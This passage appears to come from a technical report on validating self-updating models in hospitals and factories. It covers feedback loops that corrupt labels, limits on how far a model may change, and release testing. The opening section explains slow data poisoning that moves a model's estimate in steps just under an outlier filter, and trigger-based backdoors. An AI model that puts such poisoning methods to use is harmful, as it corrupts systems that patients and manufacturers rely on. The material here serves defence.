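Filters that reject unusual data offer limited protection. Suppose a system keeps a running estimate of the normal value of a measurement, ignores any reading more than 3 units from that estimate, and otherwise moves the estimate by 1% of the difference. An attacker who always supplies readings 2.9 units above the current estimate moves it by 0.029 each time. After 200 readings, the estimate has moved by 5.8 units without the filter rejecting anything. Genuine readings that arrived in between would pull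 the estimate back, but once it is more than 3 units away from them, the filter rejects them.

A more selective attack trains the model to make an error only when a particular mark or combination of values appears in the input. Performance on other inputs can remain normal.

A test of the original version misses poisoning because the attack comes later. Retesting may also miss a selective attack, since the test set is unlikely to include the attacker's chosen mark. Slow poisoning shows up as a steady movement in one direction, which can look like machine wear. To tell them apart, staff need to know where each training record came from and have some measurements that the suspected source could not alter.

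### Labels shaped by the model's own outputs

A model can also damage its training data by working well. Consider a hospital model that predicts kidney failure, with invented numbers:

1. Before the model enters use, 400 of every 1,000 patients with a certain pattern of blood results develop kidney failure. The model learns that their risk is 40%.
2. In use, it alerts staff to every patient whose risk exceeds 30%. Staff treat all 1,000 patients with this pattern and prevent half of the expected failures, so only 200 occur.
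3. The new records contain the same blood results, but with 200 failures per 1,000 patients. Unless someone has recorded the alerts and the treatment, nothing in the records explains the difference.
4. The model retrains on these records and learns that the risk is 20%, which is below the threshold for an alert.
5. The next 1,000 patients get no alert and no extra treatment, and 400 of them develop kidney failure.

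If the system retrains only on the latest period, the 400 failures push the estimate back up to 40% and the alerts return. The hospital then alternates between protecting these patients and neglecting them. If the system retrains on all its records, its estimate averages treated and untreated patients and is inaccurate for both groups.

The 20% estimate is correct for patients who receive treatment, but using it to decide who needs treatment is a mistake. Testing the original version would not reveal this mistake, because that version was right about its patients and its test data came from before anyone acted on its alerts.

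Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this loop with the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. (The Annals of Internal Medicine published the work in 2023 as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*.) In one experiment, they trained a model to predict death after admission to intensive care and divided the records into ten equal periods. In each period, they changed some recorded deaths to survivals, as if the model's correct warnings had saved those patients, and then retrained the model.

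They measured the effect with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives; random guessing would score 0.5. Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, AUC was 0.74 after one retraining, compared with 0.82 in the baseline without intervention. With the alarm threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity (the share of survivors who trigger no alarm) was 0.27 instead of 0.44, or 730 false alarms per 1,000 survivors instead of 560. The losses levelled off after one or two retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as the kidney example would suggest.

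Successful treatment may not account for the whole decline. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly classed as safe would die because staff neglected them. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, the model gives about 90 correct warnings, and treatment changes the outcome for 5% of these patients, or four or five people. The model also correctly classes about 400 survivors as safe, and neglect changes the outcome for 1% of them, or about four people. Neglect could therefore change about as many labels as treatment does.

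Vaid and colleagues tried marking the patients for whom staff had acted on a prediction, and also tried leaving those patients out of the training data. Neither remedy fully corrected the loss of specificity.

The same study suggests that frozen models can also contaminate data. In another experiment, a model's successful warnings of acute kidney injury prevented some later deaths, and the researchers then trained a new model on the resulting records to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings were effective, 185 outcomes changed, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. A company that retrains by hand therefore also faces this hazard, although it has more opportunity to look for it before releasing a new version.

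The loop can also confirm a model's mistakes. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, start from a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. If doctors believe it and offer palliative care instead of treatment, the patient dies and the record appears to prove the model right. Using 31,269 intensive-care records, they simulated updates in which false warnings turned survivors into recorded deaths. In a run that started with false alarms for 20% of survivors, this rate kept rising with further updates, while AUC remained stable. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and the ranking hardly changed. What changed was the point at which the model raised an alarm. Adam and colleagues found that the effect was much smaller when clinicians were sceptical of the predictions. (The same researchers returned to the problem in 2022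 with *Error amplification when updating deployed machine learning models*.)

They also compared ways of updating the model. False alarms rose fastest when it took a single training step on only the newest data, and more slowly when the original training data were included. Refitting the model on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research had found it the best after a hospital changed its records system. A company that discards old data to keep a model current may therefore make contaminated labels more harmful. Standard drift detectors are of limited use here because the new data match the model's predictions.

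A model can sometimes learn from its own outputs without harm. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (Doak, Smith and Ingram, 2020) describes models that retrained on a selection of their own predictions and used a method to correct wrong labels. These models generally performed better than ones that did not update. One likely reason for the difference from hospital alerts is that these predictions served only as labels, whereas an alert also changes what happens to the patient.

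Both hospital studies are simulations, so their figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict the loss in a particular hospital. Factories can have a milder form of the same problem. If operators follow the machine settings that software recommends, the records will increasingly cover only those settings, and there will be little recent data about the alternatives for the model to learn from.

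### Ranking the failures

Quality engineers commonly rank failures by severity, probability and detectability. Companies rarely have enough experience with a new learning system to estimate probability. The speed of a failure is a useful substitute because it determines how often the company has to check. The grades below are judgements for a hospital risk model that retrains every week, and the most urgent failure comes first.

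| Failure | Severity | Speed | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shaped by the model's outputs | High: patients at risk lose their alerts | One update to several months | Poor: records appear to support the model |
| Deliberate poisoning | High: the attacker can choose the target | One update to several months | Poor: the data can look normal |
| Forgetting rare cases | High for the patients affected | A few updates | Poor without stored examples |
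| Loss in one subgroup | Medium to high | One update | Moderate if records identify the group |
| Fitting noise and oscillating | Medium: alerts become inconsistent | One or two updates | Good: staff can compare versions |
| Overweighting recent data | Medium: performance falls when old conditions return | Several weeks | Good with data from other periods |

The order of this list depends on the use. In an aircraft controller, oscillation would come first, because the X-15 began to break up 17 seconds after oscillation started.

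Labels shaped by the model's outputs rank first here because the patients who lose their alerts are the ones the alerts were helping. The speed depends on which records the model learns from. One update may be enough to remove the alerts if the model uses only the latest week, but the loss builds up over months if it uses several years of records, because a week of changed outcomes then has little effect. Detectability is poor because a fall in kidney failures doesn't show whether the treatment is working or the patients have become healthier. The hospital could improve this grade by recording every alert and how staff responded, so that it could at least compare treated and untreated patients with similar blood results.

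## Setting the limits within which the model may change

Once a company knows which failures to expect, it can decide how much the model may change. Müller and colleagues recommend a controlled space, meaning quantitative boundaries and rules for how the model evolves, but they leave each company to set these itself. A workable version limits the inputs the model may receive, the parameters that may change, how far one update may move the model, how far the model may move in total from the reference version (the last fully validated one), and the outputs that may reach the process.

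The output limits are the best place to start, because medicines makers already have a method for setting them.

### The design space

ICH, the international council that harmonises medicines regulation, describes this method in its guideline Q8. The glossary, as quoted by Process Development Forum, defines a design space as the "multidimensional combination and interaction" of material properties and process parameters that have been shown to assure quality. The manufacturer proposes the space, and regulators assess and approve it. The manufacturer can then adjust its process within the space without this counting as a change, but moving outside it normally starts a regulatory approval process. According to EMA's *ICH Q8 (R2) Pharmaceutical development*, a manufacturer that shows greater understanding of its process can gain more flexibility.

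The definition requires evidence about combinations of parameters. *Q. Is the minimal approach accepted by regulators?* (2016), a blog's reproduction of official answers, states that ranges from experiments on one parameter at a time do not together form a design space.

Testing parameters one at a time can miss combinations that fail. Suppose a moulding machine has to heat plastic enough to melt it evenly without degrading it. Engineers hold the heating time (t) at 60 seconds and vary the temperature (T) from 200 to 220 °C, then hold the temperature at 210 °C and vary the time from 40 to 80 seconds. Every part passes. Suppose also that parts are good only if the heat load, (T − 210) + 0.5 × (t − 60), stays between −12 and +12. In both experiments it stayed within ±10. But at 220 °C and 80 seconds the load is 20 and the plastic degrades, and at 200 °C and 40 seconds it is −20 and the plastic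 melts unevenly. About 16% of the combinations within the two ranges fail, and the engineers tested none of them.

A fixed recipe might never go near those corners, but a system that learns to save time and energy will tend towards 200 °C and 40 seconds.

Müller and colleagues suggest that the AI operate only within the design space. This is sensible, but regulators who approve a design space approve a region of settings, not the software that chooses among them. An update to the model is still a change to a computerised system, even if every setting the updated model chooses lies inside the approved region.

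### Output bounds outside the model

A separate program or controller between the model and the equipment can check every proposed setting and block those outside the design space. In the moulding system that Müller and colleagues describe, the automation prevents changes to registered parameters beyond their validated ranges. (Some insulin dosing systems cap doses in a similar way.)

This limit holds whatever the model learns. A model that has forgotten old cases or trained on poisoned data still can't run the heater at 226 °C. The guarantee holds only if the limits are right, the learning system can't edit them, and the heater follows its commands closely enough that a setting of 220 °C doesn't produce 224 °C. The check must also cover combinations of temperature and time, because testing each separately would allow 220 °C for 80 seconds.

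An output bound doesn't make the output correct. If the right temperature for a batch is 202 °C, the model can still output 218 °C without leaving the range. The method also helps little where every possible output is sometimes right. A vial-inspection model can only accept or reject, so no permitted range separates good decisions from bad ones. The company would need an independent rule, such as rejecting every vial that fails a leak test, whatever the model's result.

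### Permitted inputs and adjustable parameters

Limits on inputs restrict the model to the conditions the company tested, such as named materials, sensor ranges and combinations of the two. When an input falls outside these limits, the fallback takes over, and the system does not learn from that input until someone has examined it. The limits guarantee only that the recorded values match the tested conditions. For example, a new type of glass can produce pixel values within the usual range and still cause the model to make errors.

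The company should also list the parameters that may change and freeze the rest. Staff can compare files to confirm that the frozen part has not changed, as they would for a static model. But the outputs depend on both parts, so a change in the adjustable part can alter the result for any input.

Which parameters are frozen seems to matter more than how many. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports experiments that froze one group of a language model's parameters at a time during training. Freezing a particular part of the output layer reduced forgetting without slowing the new learning, and comparisons with equally large groups elsewhere showed that the effect depended on location. The protection failed in a small model whose training was so aggressive that its earlier abilities collapsed.

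### Measuring how far a model has moved

Capping the change in a model's weights does not by itself limit the change in its behaviour. If a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and a is 1,000, raising b by only 0.01 adds 10 to the output for each unit of input. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a similar example to show that an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can change a model's function by an arbitrarily large amount. A large change in the weights can also leave the outputs the same, since large networks can have many different sets of weights that produce the same outputs.

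Caps on individual weights are weaker still, because many small changes can add up to a large one. If each of a million weights moves by 0.001, the model as a whole moves a distance of 0.001 × √1,000,000, or 1. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports a case in which every weight stayed within half a rounding step of its stored value, but the combined movement was large, and the usual estimate of its effect on the outputs was wrong by a factor of 196 to 383.

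Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared several measures of how much a model changes in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, retrained it on digits alone, and recorded how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Different measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities are from the old model's, accounted for 96%. In their experiments with language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

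The result does not hold everywhere. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link between divergence and forgetting on one data set, but on a biomedical one, greater divergence often went with less forgetting. Each comparison had only six observations, so this is more a reason for caution than a refutation. Both studies measured divergence on the new training task. A company that wants to protect old abilities should also measure it on the old cases.

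The company can keep a fixed set of reference inputs and compare the outputs of the candidate, live and reference versions on them. When the outputs are decisions, it can count how often the versions disagree. If two versions disagree on at most 1% of cases, their error rates can differ by at most one percentage point, because cases on which they agree add nothing to the difference. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this fact to build a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers as long as disagreement is rare.

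However, the limit applies to the average. For the heart monitor, 1% is 100 changed results, and all of them could be for the 1,000 patients with pacemakers. Important groups therefore need their own limits.

### Limits per update and in total

Suppose a model chooses the moulding temperature from the properties of each batch of plastic, while the heating time stays at 60 seconds. The company has validated temperature settings from 200 to 220 °C, and the reference version of the model chooses 210 °C for a standard plastic. Each update may change the temperature chosen for this plastic by at most 1 °C, and no version may choose a temperature for it more than 5 °C from the reference version's 210 °C. The release software rejects any candidate that breaks a limit and keeps the current version in use.

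| Update | Live version (°C) | Candidate (°C) | Step (°C) | Distance from reference (°C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210.0 | 210.8 | +0.8 | 0.8 | Accepted |
| 2 | 210.8 | 213.8 | +3.0 | 3.8 | Rejected: step too large |
| 3 | 210.8 | 211.7 | +0.9 | 1.7 | Accepted |
| 4 | 211.7 | 212.6 | +0.9 | 2.6 | Accepted |
| 5 | 212.6 | 213.5 | +0.9 | 3.5 | Accepted |
| 6 | 213.5 | 214.4 | +0.9 | 4.4 | Accepted |
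| 7 | 214.4 | 215.3 | +0.9 | 5.3 | Rejected: too far from reference |
| 8 | 214.4 | 214.1 | −0.3 | 4.1 | Accepted |

At update 2, only the limit per update stops the jump, because 213.8 °C is within both the total limit and the validated range. From update 3, the model drifts in steps that each look harmless, until the total limit stops it at update 7. Without the total limit, the same steps would take the set-point past 220 °C at update 13.

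The external bound has not blocked any requests so far. But suppose that after update 8 a faulty moisture reading leads the live version to request 226 °C for one batch. The limits on movement only compare versions on the standard plastic, and no version has changed, so only the external bound blocks the request.

None of the three limits prevents small oscillations. A model that alternates between 209.6 and 210.4 °C changes by at most 0.8 °C per step and stays within 0.4 °C of the reference.

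The limit per update controls how fast the model can change only if the frequency of updates is also limited. A model updated weekly needs at least five weeks to move 5 °C, which gives people time to notice, but one updated hourly can move that far in five hours. The total limit works only if change is measured from a fixed reference version. If staff replace the reference with the live version every month without full validation, the model can move another 5 °C each month.

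The company also has to choose between rejecting an oversized step and shortening it. Suppose the jump at update 2 was right because a new supplier's plastic needs 213.8 °C. If every later candidate gives the same temperature, the software will reject them all and the model will stay at 210.8 °C. Shortening each step to 1 °C would bring it to 213.8 °C in three updates, but three nights of bad data would move it just as far. Rejection is safer where someone can investigate promptly. The conditions for stopping learning should cover what else happens when a candidate breaks a limit.

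### Learning only a correction

The simplest way to build limits into the learning is to freeze the model and let the system learn a small correction to its output, often called a calibration layer. If the frozen model chooses a temperature f, the system could use

f + b + a × (f − 210)

and learn only a and b. As long as f lies between 200 and 220 °C, the correction is at most |b| + 10 × |a|. If the company limits b to ±3 and a to ±0.2, every output stays within 5 °C of the reference version's output for the same input. Here a bound on parameters does bound behaviour, because the path from parameter to output is short enough to calculate by hand.

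A correction of this kind cannot teach a model anything very new. On an inspection line, it could make the model more or less likely to reject a vial, but could not enable it to recognise a new type of crack. The correction can still be unsafe, because it can shift the point at which a model raises an alarm, as happened in Adam and colleagues' hospital simulation.

### Penalising distance from the reference version

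The system can also adjust the whole model, with a penalty in the training objective for moving away from the reference. The penalty discourages movement but does not cap it. Suppose training chooses the set-point s that minimises (s − d)² + β(s − 210)², where d is the temperature that best fits the new data and β is the strength of the penalty. This gives s = (d + 210β)/(1 + β). With β = 1, the set-point moves half of the way from 210 °C to d. It goes to 212 °C if d is 214 °C, and to 220 °C if bad data raise d to 230 °C.

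The effect also depends on the kind of distance the penalty measures. Usama and Qadir (2026) tested this in *Where Did the Update Go?* on language models that answered multiple-choice questions. Before each update, they declared a region of inputs where the model's decisions were supposed to change, and they counted every changed decision outside it as leakage. Declaring a region adds a useful rule to a controlled space, because it limits where the model may change as well as how much.

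Even a narrow update can change a model's decisions on other subjects. Training one 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions changed 22.1% of its medical decisions, but also 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects. Average accuracy on those other subjects rose by 1.1 points, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed that 7.7% of the decisions had switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

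Training the model to file science and technology news under business changed 21.8% of its decisions outside news. Across this update and the medical one, on two models, penalising movement in the weights or replaying the old model's answers still left leakage of 6.5% to 20.4%. Anchoring penalises differences from the old model's output probabilities on unlabelled questions in the format used in live operation. It cut leakage from the news update to 1.6% and preserved the intended change. Part of that reduction was an artefact of the test, because the model had learned to prefer a particular answer letter. With the answers shuffled, anchoring still reduced leakage from 7.9% to 1.8%.

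Anchoring alone gives no guarantee. That comes from a separate statistical test, which compares the old and new models on live inputs outside the declared region. If no decision changes in 451 cases, the test can certify leakage of at most 2%, with at most a 5% risk of certifying an update that exceeds this. It assumes that:

- the developer fixed the region before training
- the cases are independent random draws from live use
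- nobody used those cases to train or choose the update
- the outputs are clear decisions

The last condition excludes free conversation, where processing the same requests in different groups changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses.

Bounds on successive updates add up, so 20 certificates of 5% each total 100% and guarantee nothing about the overall change. After four anchored updates to the same 7-billion-parameter model, adding the separate bounds gave a limit of 12.0% on changes outside all the declared regions, while comparing the final model directly with the original gave 5.2%. A company should therefore test the total change from the reference version directly. If it uses the test results to decide which version to release, it also needs new test cases for the next round or a stricter test that accounts for reusing the old ones.

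### Projecting outputs or parameters into a safe set

Projection replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted one. In the moulding example with two parameters, the model might propose 220 °C for 80 seconds. If the company scales both parameters by their ranges, the nearest combination with an acceptable heat load is 216 °C for 72 seconds. The projected setting is safe if the safe set is defined correctly, but it may not suit the batch.

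Limits on how far a classifier may change can be set on its output probabilities. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) requires every possible answer to keep at least e^−H times the probability that a frozen reference model gives it, where H is a limit the operator sets. With H = 1, the factor is about 0.37. A simple way to meet this requirement is to average the two models' probabilities, with a weight of 37% on the reference model and 63% on the learned model.

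This prevents the learned model from ruling out an answer that is likely under the reference, but the decision may still change. If the reference gives a 0.9 probability that a vial is cracked, the combined system could give 0.33, and a line that rejects vials at 0.5 would accept it. To keep that vial's probability above 0.5, the operator would have to set H below 0.59.

The full method changes the network's internal calculations and checks the result each time the model runs. If it cannot show that the output meets the limits, the system uses the reference model's output. The guarantee does not depend on having correct answers or on trusting the learned part. It does require valid mathematical bounds, accounting for rounding errors, on how internal changes affect the output. It limits the loss relative to the reference model but does not guarantee accuracy. A simpler correction of the final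 output, with the same probability floor, achieved a benefit of 5.6 thousandths of a nat (a unit of prediction error), compared with 6.5 for the full method, and added 25% to the running time instead of 42%. The simpler version is probably the better choice for most companies, because staff and inspectors can understand it.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, project the parameters instead. Before the model starts learning in use, their method calculates a permitted interval for each parameter and proves that every combination of values within those intervals keeps average performance on an earlier task above a chosen minimum. After each update, the software moves any parameter outside its interval back to the nearest end. Because the proof covers combinations, it avoids the error of testing one parameter at a time. It also holds for any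 training data, including poisoned data.

The proof requires test examples that are independent draws from the conditions the guarantee covers and were not used in training, and a performance measure with fixed upper and lower limits. A finite sample also requires a safety margin, which for accuracy is √(ln(1/β)/2N) with N examples and a risk β that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and a 5% risk, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a worst-case accuracy of 95% on the examples guarantees only 91.1% in general. If a new type of glass arrives, the guarantee still covers only the old glass. It covers a subgroup only if the company runs the calculation for that subgroup.

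The calculated bounds become looser as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only a final layer in their experiments with larger pretrained models. For now, the method suits a small model or a small trainable part of a large one.

### How tight to make the limits

Tight limits can prevent a model from following a real change. If wear on the moulding machine raises the ideal temperature by 0.9 °C a month, a model that may move 5 °C in total can follow it for five months. In the sixth month, the ideal reaches 215.4 °C, which is beyond the limit, and the company has to validate a new reference version or accept a growing error. Limits can also reduce the improvement an update was meant to bring. In Usama and Qadir's tests, an unconstrained update raised one model's accuracy on medical questions by 2.8 points,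 while anchored versions gained only 1.5 to 2.2 points. A stronger penalty on the training questions themselves almost eliminated the change in how models classified the news.

Loose limits allow versions of the model that the company has little evidence about. A total limit of 5 °C gives little assurance if the company has tested only the version that sets 210 °C for the standard plastic. It should also build versions that set 205 and 215 °C for that plastic, and test them on every permitted plastic. If the correction has only two parameters, the company can test every combination of their extreme values. A network with a million adjustable weights has far too many combinations to test, so the company must either rely on a mathematical proof or limit the network's behaviour directly.

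To choose the limits, the company can run several years of production records through the update procedure with no limits applied and note how far the model moves in periods when staff know the process was sound. If it never moved more than 0.6 °C in one update or 4 °C in total, limits of 1 °C and 5 °C leave some room. The limits must still stay within the validated range. If the records show that the model needs to move 12 °C, the company needs a wider validation study before it can set a wider limit.

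Giving a model a larger space in which to change does not always help it learn a new task. In one of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' tests with handwritten digits, a model restricted to the intervals from their basic method reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. They then used some data from that task to decide which weights to leave free, and froze the other 82.5% in advance. Average accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. A company that expects tool wear or a new supplier can plan for that change in the same way, but it needs examples of the change before it sets the limits.

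## Checking the training data and each new version before release

A new version can stay within its limits and still be worse than the one it replaces. Each candidate version therefore has to pass a predefined release test before it goes live. When a system trains on data from live use, checking has to start with those data, because a fault in them can make the candidate worse and the figures used to judge it unreliable.

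Suppose the maker of the heart monitor has a PCCP that allows automatic updates. Every night, the system collects one recording from each of its 10,000 patients, including the 1,000 with pacemakers, and trains a candidate version on these recordings.

### Data checks and quarantine

New recordings first go into quarantine, a store that the training software cannot read. Software then checks them for missing values, impossible readings, duplicates and recordings of unknown origin, which could be an attempt to poison the training data. It also compares the whole night's recordings with those of earlier weeks, since a fault can shift thousands of readings slightly without making any of them impossible.

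Training data need stricter checks than data for immediate use. If an electrode is loose, the monitor still has to interpret the signal as well as it can, but it doesn't have to learn from the recording. Some faults are also discovered only later. If technicians calibrate the sensors every week, the company can hold recordings back from training until the next calibration confirms that the sensors were working properly. This delays learning by up to a week, but the company is less likely to have to remove bad data from a model already in use.

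Strict checks can also remove cases the model needs. Suppose a filter for odd waveforms rejects 300 recordings a night, or 3%. If 200 of them come from pacemaker patients, the model loses 20% of its training data on that group and only about 1% on everyone else. Someone should therefore review rejected recordings before deleting them, and the system should report rejections by group. PIC/S's draft Annex 22 requires companies to document and justify any exclusion of test data, and the same rule should apply to the training data of a system that keeps learning.

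### Verifying the labels

Nurses label alarms by confirming or dismissing them, and the software labels any recording without an alarm as normal. A dangerous rhythm that the monitor misses therefore enters the training data as normal unless someone corrects the label. A cardiologist could read a random sample of 200 recordings each night. If all 200 labels are right, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of that night's labels are wrong. But if only 30 of the 10,000 recordings show dangerous rhythms, the sample will contain an average of 0.6 of them and provide almost no evidence about whether they are labeled correctly. The cardiologist should also read every recording with an alarm and those where the monitor came close to raising one.

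Test labels need to meet a higher standard than training labels. The draft annex calls for a "very high degree of correctness" in test labels, for example through independent verification by several experts. A good test can detect when wrong training labels have made a model worse, but wrong test labels hide this. If nurses on one ward routinely dismiss a type of genuine alarm, and their labels are used for both training and testing, a version that stays silent in those cases will score higher than one that raises the alarm. The test labels should therefore come from people or instruments that did not supply the training labels.

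Labels can also arrive late, or only for some cases. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) points out that software can still evaluate a system by calculating its errors on the labelled cases alone. But those cases are rarely a random selection. Nurses judge an alarm within minutes, while a missed rhythm may not be found until weeks later, so early scores include the false alarms and leave out most of the misses. An extreme case is a blood test for early cancer that Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) discuss in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Its results are checked against doctors' diagnoses within 30 months, so the company could wait that long to learn how a new version had performed on new patients.

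### Training the candidate

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that process personal data, compares two ways of retraining. Incremental training continues from the existing version using new data. It is faster, but the system may forget what it learned earlier. Full retraining starts again on old and new data together. It needs more computing but avoids biases that build up over many increments. According to the chapter, many organisations retrain fully every month or year and make smaller incremental updates in between for urgent changes.

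The choice also affects how easily a company can undo a mistake. Suppose staff discover in June that a batch of recordings from March was faulty. With full retraining, they delete the batch and train the next candidate without it. With incremental training, every version since March builds on the faulty batch, so staff have to return to the last version trained before it and repeat all the later updates.

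### Comparing the candidate with two earlier versions

Equally good versions score slightly differently by chance, so release rules often allow a small loss. Suppose a new version's detection rate for dangerous rhythms may be up to 0.5 percentage points below the live version's. If the first version detects 95% and each update loses the full 0.5 points, the system will detect 85% after 20 updates, even though each one passed. With nightly updates, this takes less than three weeks.

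Comparing each candidate with the reference version prevents this, just as the total limit on movement stops slow drift. If no candidate may fall more than 1 point below the reference version's 95%, the first two updates pass and the third fails. The comparison with the live version is still worth keeping because, without it, a system that had improved to 98% could drop to 94% in one night and remain within the limit.

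A stricter clause in the draft annex, headed "No decrease", requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. The clause fits a model that replaces human inspectors or an older machine, but the draft does not specify whether an earlier version of the model counts as such a process. If it does, the company is not allowed to plan for any drop in performance between versions.

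### The bio-creep study

Drug researchers call this gradual loss bio-creep. It can occur when developers only have to show that each new drug is not much worse than the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon investigated whether it would also affect medical software that its maker updates under an automatic approval policy.

The simulated software classified patients as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity was the share of ill patients it identified, and its specificity was the share of healthy patients it cleared. A new version was acceptable if it was at most 5 percentage points worse than the comparison version on each measure and better on at least one. Each simulation ran 50 times. The table gives sensitivity under six policies. The results for specificity were similar in the first two simulations, and the policies ranked in much the same order in the third.

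| Policy | What the candidate must be acceptable against | Candidates slowly worsen: final result | Candidates rise and fall: final result | Candidates learn from more data: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | Nothing; every candidate goes live | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | The live version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
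| Baseline | The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | As BAC, with a larger error allowance after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated with each update. Every candidate was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Under Reset, which compares each candidate only with the live version, sensitivity ended about 7 points below that of the first version.

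Comparing candidates only with the first version, as the Baseline policy does, failed in a different way. In the second simulation, candidates improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Once the live version was well ahead of the first, a candidate could be worse than the live version and still pass. Baseline approved about 42 updates on average, compared with about three under Reset, and performance rose and fell with the candidates.

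BAC and BABR came close to the best result in both simulations, but they were slower to approve good updates. When candidates trained on a growing body of data, all the policies that allowed updates eventually reached a sensitivity of about 95%, though the cautious ones took longer. The Blind policy had the best average here only because nearly all the candidates were good, which a company can't know in advance. When every candidate was 4 points better than the live version, the delay lowered average sensitivity by less, to 75.3% under BAC compared with 79.0% under Blind.

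None of this can be safely applied to a changing population. In a final simulation, candidates were worse than the live version on average but better at certain times. BAC approved some of them at those times, and sensitivity ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the version that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such methods control the error rate only if all the data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. This limitation matters because a changing process is the main reason to let a system learn, and the paper aims to design policies for shifting data.

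The simulations were built to provoke particular failures, so they cannot show how often bio-creep happens in practice, but they indicate that a company needs more than one comparison. Keeping every approved version takes little storage for most models, and testing each new version against all of them checks for both slow decline and the sudden loss of an earlier gain.

### Why an improvement needs a statistical margin

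Taken literally, Müller and colleagues' condition that the quality score must improve lets through almost half of the updates that are only as good as the live version. Suppose the heart monitor's test contains 2,000 recordings, and the candidate and the live version disagree on 100 of them. If the two are equally good, each has an even chance of being right on each of those 100, and the candidate will score higher 46% of the time.

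To cut this to 5%, the company can require the candidate to be right on at least 59 of the 100. At 59, it has 18 more right answers than the live version, an improvement of 0.9 points. But the test will then often reject real improvements. A candidate that is truly 0.5 points better will pass only about one time in four.

The same uncertainty applies when a company allows a new version to be slightly worse than the live one. On this test, a candidate that measures 0.3 points worse than the live version could really be 1.1 points worse. It would have to measure about 0.3 points better for the company to be 95% confident that it is no more than 0.5 points worse. A company that wants to use a margin this small needs a larger test.

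Repeated testing also raises the chance of accepting a worthless update. If each check has a 5% chance of accepting one, the chance of accepting at least one out of 20 independent worthless updates is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An update that is as good as the live version does no direct harm, and a clearly worse one is less likely to pass each check. But with 365 updates a year, even a small chance per check can let a worse update through.

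The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. With 20 tests, each gets 0.25%, and the candidate must be right on 65 of the 100 disputed recordings, an improvement of 1.5 points. If a system updates indefinitely, each test's share shrinks until no candidate can pass. Feng, Emerson and Simon avoided this by applying the limit to a moving window. Their BAC policy kept the expected number of bad approvals within each window of 15 time points to at most 0.2, and a test's share of that allowance became available again once the test had left the window. Another solution is to train every night but submit a candidate only once a month. This reduces the number of tests to 12 a year, and a month's improvement is easier to distinguish from chance than a night's.

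A new version should be released only if the maker can show that it is no worse than the current one. The rules for retrained models set by China's device regulator, the NMPA, which does not allow devices to learn in use, illustrate the risk of requiring evidence of a difference instead. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the NMPA treats retraining on new data as a major change, which needs a new submission, if performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. Comparing with the registered version protects well against gradual loss. But suppose a test contains 100 dangerous rhythms, and a new version misses five that the registered version detected and gains none. In a two-sided test, a difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the change is not significant at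 the usual 5% level and counts as minor. If the maker's test set is small, a real deterioration can therefore fail to trigger a review.

### Reusing one test set

The calculations so far assume new data for each test. Good test data are expensive, so companies are tempted to reuse the same set, but each result then reveals something about that set. If developers keep only the changes that score well, later versions gradually adapt to the set's chance features.

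Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, show that reusing a test set can lead to the approval of worse models. Four of the six researchers worked at FDA. They started their simulation with the best possible model, so every change was for the worse. A simulated developer tried 50 changes on one test set of 100 cases, at a 10% error rate for each test. After an approval, the developer pushed the model further in the same direction. In 75% of runs, the developer got at least one inferior model approved. By the end, the AUC had risen by at least 0.02 according to the tests, but had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

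If software automatically retrains with different random settings after each rejection, it will eventually produce a version that passes by luck, even without a developer's involvement. The release check has to count every attempt, including the rejected ones.

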